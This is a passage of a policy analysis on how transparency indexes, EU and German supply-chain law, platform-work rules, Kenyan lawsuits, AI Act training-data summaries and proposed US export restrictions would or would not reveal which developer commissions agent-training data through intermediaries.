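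A developer could get full marks without revealing an agent-training order. The source of Alder's 2,000 spreadsheet tasks might never rank among its five largest by volume. A source is whoever the developer gets the data from, so if Alder had bought through the trading company Birch, it could truthfully name Birch. A developer can also get the point for labour practices by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. The item on instructions is the most revealing because it covers what the developer told an outside vendor to make. A developer that published its specification for graded office tasks would reveal that it was building an office agent.

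### Supply-chain law

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers and to act on what they find. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus* describes a duty that covers a company's global "chain of activities" and gives priority to the worst risks. In principle, the duty could cover a subcontractor in Nairobi several tiers below the client.

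The EU narrowed the directive before any company had to obey it. The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Non-EU companies are covered if they have €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the change may remove 70 per cent of the companies previously covered. The EU also dropped the common rules on civil liability, so whether a worker can sue a client will depend on national law.

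These changes took effect on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass national laws, and companies first have to comply a year later, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. The directive therefore doesn't require any developer to check anything before July 2029.

Google and Amazon are almost certainly large enough to be covered. Mercor probably isn't, since its worldwide revenue was running at about $1.2 billion a year in the first half of 2026, less than the law's threshold for EU revenue alone. Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* describes "anti-trickle-down" provisions that keep big companies from passing their obligations on to small suppliers. A companion law on sustainability reporting limits what companies may ask of suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to JD Supra's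 *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. Nearly all the environment companies have fewer than 20 employees.

Even at full strength, the directive would do little to expose a hidden client, because the client collects the information. If Alder were large enough, it would have to find out how the outsourcing firm in Manila treats its staff. But the staff would gain no general right to learn Alder's name, and Alder wouldn't have to publish a list of its suppliers.

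Germany has had a similar law, the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, since 2023. It covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany and deals mainly with their direct suppliers. A company has to investigate indirect suppliers only if it has concrete indications of a violation by them. A German developer could therefore legally know nothing about its vendor's subcontractors until it learned of a possible violation from a complaint or a news story. The threshold is based on employees, not sales, so a Californian developer with millions of German users and a small Berlin office isn't covered. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the annual public reports the act requires but keep most of its due diligence duties.

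### Platform workers and intermediaries

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with subcontracting tiers more directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them, as most crowdwork platforms do. Workers a platform hires through an intermediary must get the same level of protection under the directive as those it hires itself. The platform must also tell the authorities and workers' representatives which intermediaries it has contracts with.

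GlobalLogic, for example, uses at least seven staffing firms to supply some of the Americans who rate Google's AI answers. A platform with the same arrangement in the EU would have to name all of those firms but not Google, because the directive doesn't count a client as an intermediary. The directive also covers only work done inside the EU, so it doesn't cover a labeller in Kenya, even if the platform is European.

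An international treaty could apply to Kenya. In June 2025 the conference of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, decided to draw up a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation, with final negotiations scheduled for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and those countries then need their own laws and inspectors. This one is about working conditions, so any better information about clients would be a by-product.

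### Suing the client in Kenya

Workers in Kenya have tried to hold the client responsible in court. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued both Sama and Meta in Nairobi in 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not operate there. The employment court ruled in February 2023 that he could sue Meta. More than 180 other moderators brought a second case that March, and in an interim ruling in June a judge treated Meta as their principal employer and Sama as its agent. Meta appealed, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed against it in Kenya, leaving the trial to decide whether Meta wronged the moderators.

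A lawsuit can reveal information that no disclosure rule covers, because a court can order companies to produce contracts and other records. But the moderators could sue Meta only because they knew they were working for it. Alex and Bill, who labelled text for OpenAI at Sama, did not know their client at first. At that point they could have sued only Sama, and would have learned OpenAI's name only if Sama's documents came out in the case.

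In 2024 Kenyan politicians tried to shield companies that outsource from such claims. The Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, sponsored the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which would make the outsourcing firm, and not its client, answer for claims by the firm's employees. Some accounts mistakenly call the bill a law. President William Ruto added to the confusion in December 2024 by telling an audience that Kenya had already changed the law so that nobody would take the outsourcing companies to court again. That month he also signed a separate act with almost the same title, which dealt mainly with banking and lending.

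If the shield became law, workers could still sue the vendor, but they would have less reason to ask for the client's records, and the client would not need to appear in court.

### The AI Act's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of what it trained the model on, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training, including the later stages in which models learn to act as agents. Only the developer has this duty, so vendors don't have to publish anything.

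Purchased data could appear in two parts of the form. One is for private datasets from third parties, such as data intermediaries. The developer has to list these by name only if they are "publicly known", so a secret dataset can stay off the list. The other part includes data labelled by people whom the developer commissioned, and human-made data for reinforcement learning. The developer has to describe this data briefly but doesn't have to name a vendor. An off-the-shelf package of tasks would probably belong in the first part and Alder's custom order in the second. The form doesn't mention RL environments, and a developer might argue that a simulated accounting program isn't training content.

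Developers have used this freedom. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, says that none of its private third-party datasets is publicly known. This may well be true even though Silva could name 15 companies that supply Google, because the form covers datasets rather than vendors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "N/A" for named datasets, and the description below that entry mentions third parties and "a diverse set of domains and contexts". California also requires a public summary of training data, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is similarly general, referring to third-party partners and "human trainers".

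The form would not show the size of an agent-training order either. Developers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens (fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. If each of Alder's 2,000 tasks came to 50,000 tokens, the order would add 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token total. The summary is due only when the model goes on sale in the EU, after training is over. A developer that keeps an agent for its own use does not have to publish a summary.

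Compliance has been patchy. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by early August 2026, just after the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported that it could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had found 80 summaries, including some from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, but counted 46 models without one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave two models from the small developer Pleias an A+ for both. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers are complying. Stricter enforcement might produce fuller descriptions, but a developer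 could comply fully without naming any vendor.

The regulator can learn more than the public. The act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from and how they obtained it, and to give it to the AI Office on request (some open models are exempt). Alder could still answer such a request if it bought through Birch, since it knows what it bought. But Birch's involvement would make a false answer less risky for Alder, because the vendor's records name Birch and would not contradict Alder.

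### American proposals to restrict data sales

The American debate is about selling training data to Chinese developers. Dagher argues in *Lawfare* that policymakers can stop these sales with tools they already have. In February 2024 President Biden declared that China's acquisition of Americans' personal data in bulk threatened national security, and by April 2025 the Justice Department had written a rule to restrict it. Dagher wants to build on this rule, but it doesn't cover the sales he wants to stop, because it excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, such as a copy of an accounting program with 2,000 graded tasks.

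Dagher therefore proposes a new presidential order and a new Justice Department rule. Both would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Existing law is sufficient in that Congress would not have to act, but the government would still have to write the restriction.

Dagher's proposal would bar vendors from selling to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, vendors would have to find out who owns the customer and what the data will be used to train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs. This is the only measure here that would require a vendor to check whether a buyer is acting for someone else. Checking who owns Birch would not reveal Alder if Birch's owners had no connection with it. But Birch would also have to say what the tasks were for, and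 a trading company would struggle to give a believable answer without naming someone else. Dagher doesn't propose that vendors report these answers to the government, so an investigator would still need a reason to ask for them.

The rule would cover data made to a customer's specification but not anything open to the general public. Dagher limits it this way to avoid conflicting with free-speech law and with an exemption for "informational materials" in the emergency powers act. An off-the-shelf package that a vendor sells privately to five companies fits neither description well, and resellers would have a strong incentive to exploit that gap.

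Dagher also expects whistleblowers to help. An existing programme pays people who report violations of the emergency powers act 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, so a $5 million fine could earn an informant between $500,000 and $1.5 million. He thinks this would work well in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors. But most contractors don't know the client's name, so they would have nothing to report. The reward would matter more to someone who is likely to know it, such as a vendor's sales manager.

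Representative Michael McCaul has so far only threatened to deny government contracts to vendors with Chinese customers. Doing so would require no new export rule, but a 15-person environment company with three private customers could ignore it. Congress or the contracting agencies would have to make having no Chinese customers a condition of government contracts, presumably by asking vendors to certify who their customers are, and a vendor that had sold to Birch could sign that certificate in good faith.

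One objection to a ban is that data is hard to control. Dagher replies that the vendors have few customers, and that smuggling is no reason to give up export controls on chips. Chinese developers could also turn to vendors outside the United States, such as Appen, or make more of their own tasks. A ban could make agent-training orders harder to trace, because it would give Chinese developers, who can now order openly, a strong reason to use a company like Birch.

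### What the rules have in common

The table shows what would come out if Alder ordered its tasks through Birch and each rule applied.

| Rule | Who informs whom | Where the duty stops | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index (voluntary) | Developer informs the public | The company the developer bought from | Birch's name, if the order is among Alder's five largest sources |
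| EU due-diligence directive, from July 2029 | Large client examines its suppliers | No fixed tier | Working conditions |
| German supply-chain act | Large client examines its suppliers | Direct suppliers, unless there are signs of harm further down | Working conditions |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform informs authorities and workers' representatives | The platform's own intermediaries | Names of staffing firms |
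| AI Act, public summary | Developer informs the public | The developer | That Alder used human-made data |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Developer informs the AI Office on request | The developer | Where the tasks came from, if Alder answers honestly |
| Dagher's proposal | Customer informs the vendor | The vendor's customer | Birch's owners and the purpose it gives |

These rules are meant to protect workers, copyright holders and personal data, or to preserve America's lead over China, not to reveal who is training agents. Whether they apply therefore depends on things like a company's size, a worker's location or a buyer's nationality. An agent-training order may be small, contain no personal data and go to a domestic buyer that pays its accountants well. Labour and export laws would then give no one a reason to examine it, and the AI Act's public summary could cover it in a sentence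 about human-made data without identifying it.

### The case against wider disclosure

A rule that did cover agent training might require vendors and developers to report each order and the end client's name to a regulator or the public. Developers would object that orders reveal trade secrets. Google has also said that detailed reporting "provides a roadmap for attackers" who want to reconstruct or manipulate its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

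This argument is stronger against publishing a dataset's contents than against naming the company that made it. Silva found 30 vendors in public sources, so attackers can do the same. Still, the Mercor data theft in March 2026 shows that vendors are worth attacking, and a complete list would help thieves choose targets. Reporting in confidence to a regulator would answer most of the objection, though the regulator's files would also be a target. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, and Wan and colleagues found that such developers are generally more open. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more to lose from disclosure.

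The burden on vendors is a weaker objection if the report is short. A vendor already knows what it made, how much it charged and whose name was on the order, and could send that to a regulator in an afternoon. Finding out whether Birch is buying for someone else takes much longer, and a vendor with 15 employees has no compliance department. Exempting small orders would help such vendors, but it would also let Alder avoid the rule by splitting its purchase among several vendors.

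Companies could also move the work to countries without such a rule. Ruto's promise about lawsuits shows that some governments will compete for outsourcing by offering clients protection. The EU's AI Act puts the duty on whoever sells a model in Europe, so it still applies if the data work moves to Nairobi or Singapore. But it doesn't cover a developer that sells only in its home market outside Europe, or one that never sells its agent.

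Dagher accepts that some data will always get through and thinks raising China's costs is enough. This is reasonable if the aim is to slow a competitor, since every delay helps. But if the aim is to keep anyone from training a dangerous agent, one developer with $1 million and a cooperative trading company could defeat the rule.
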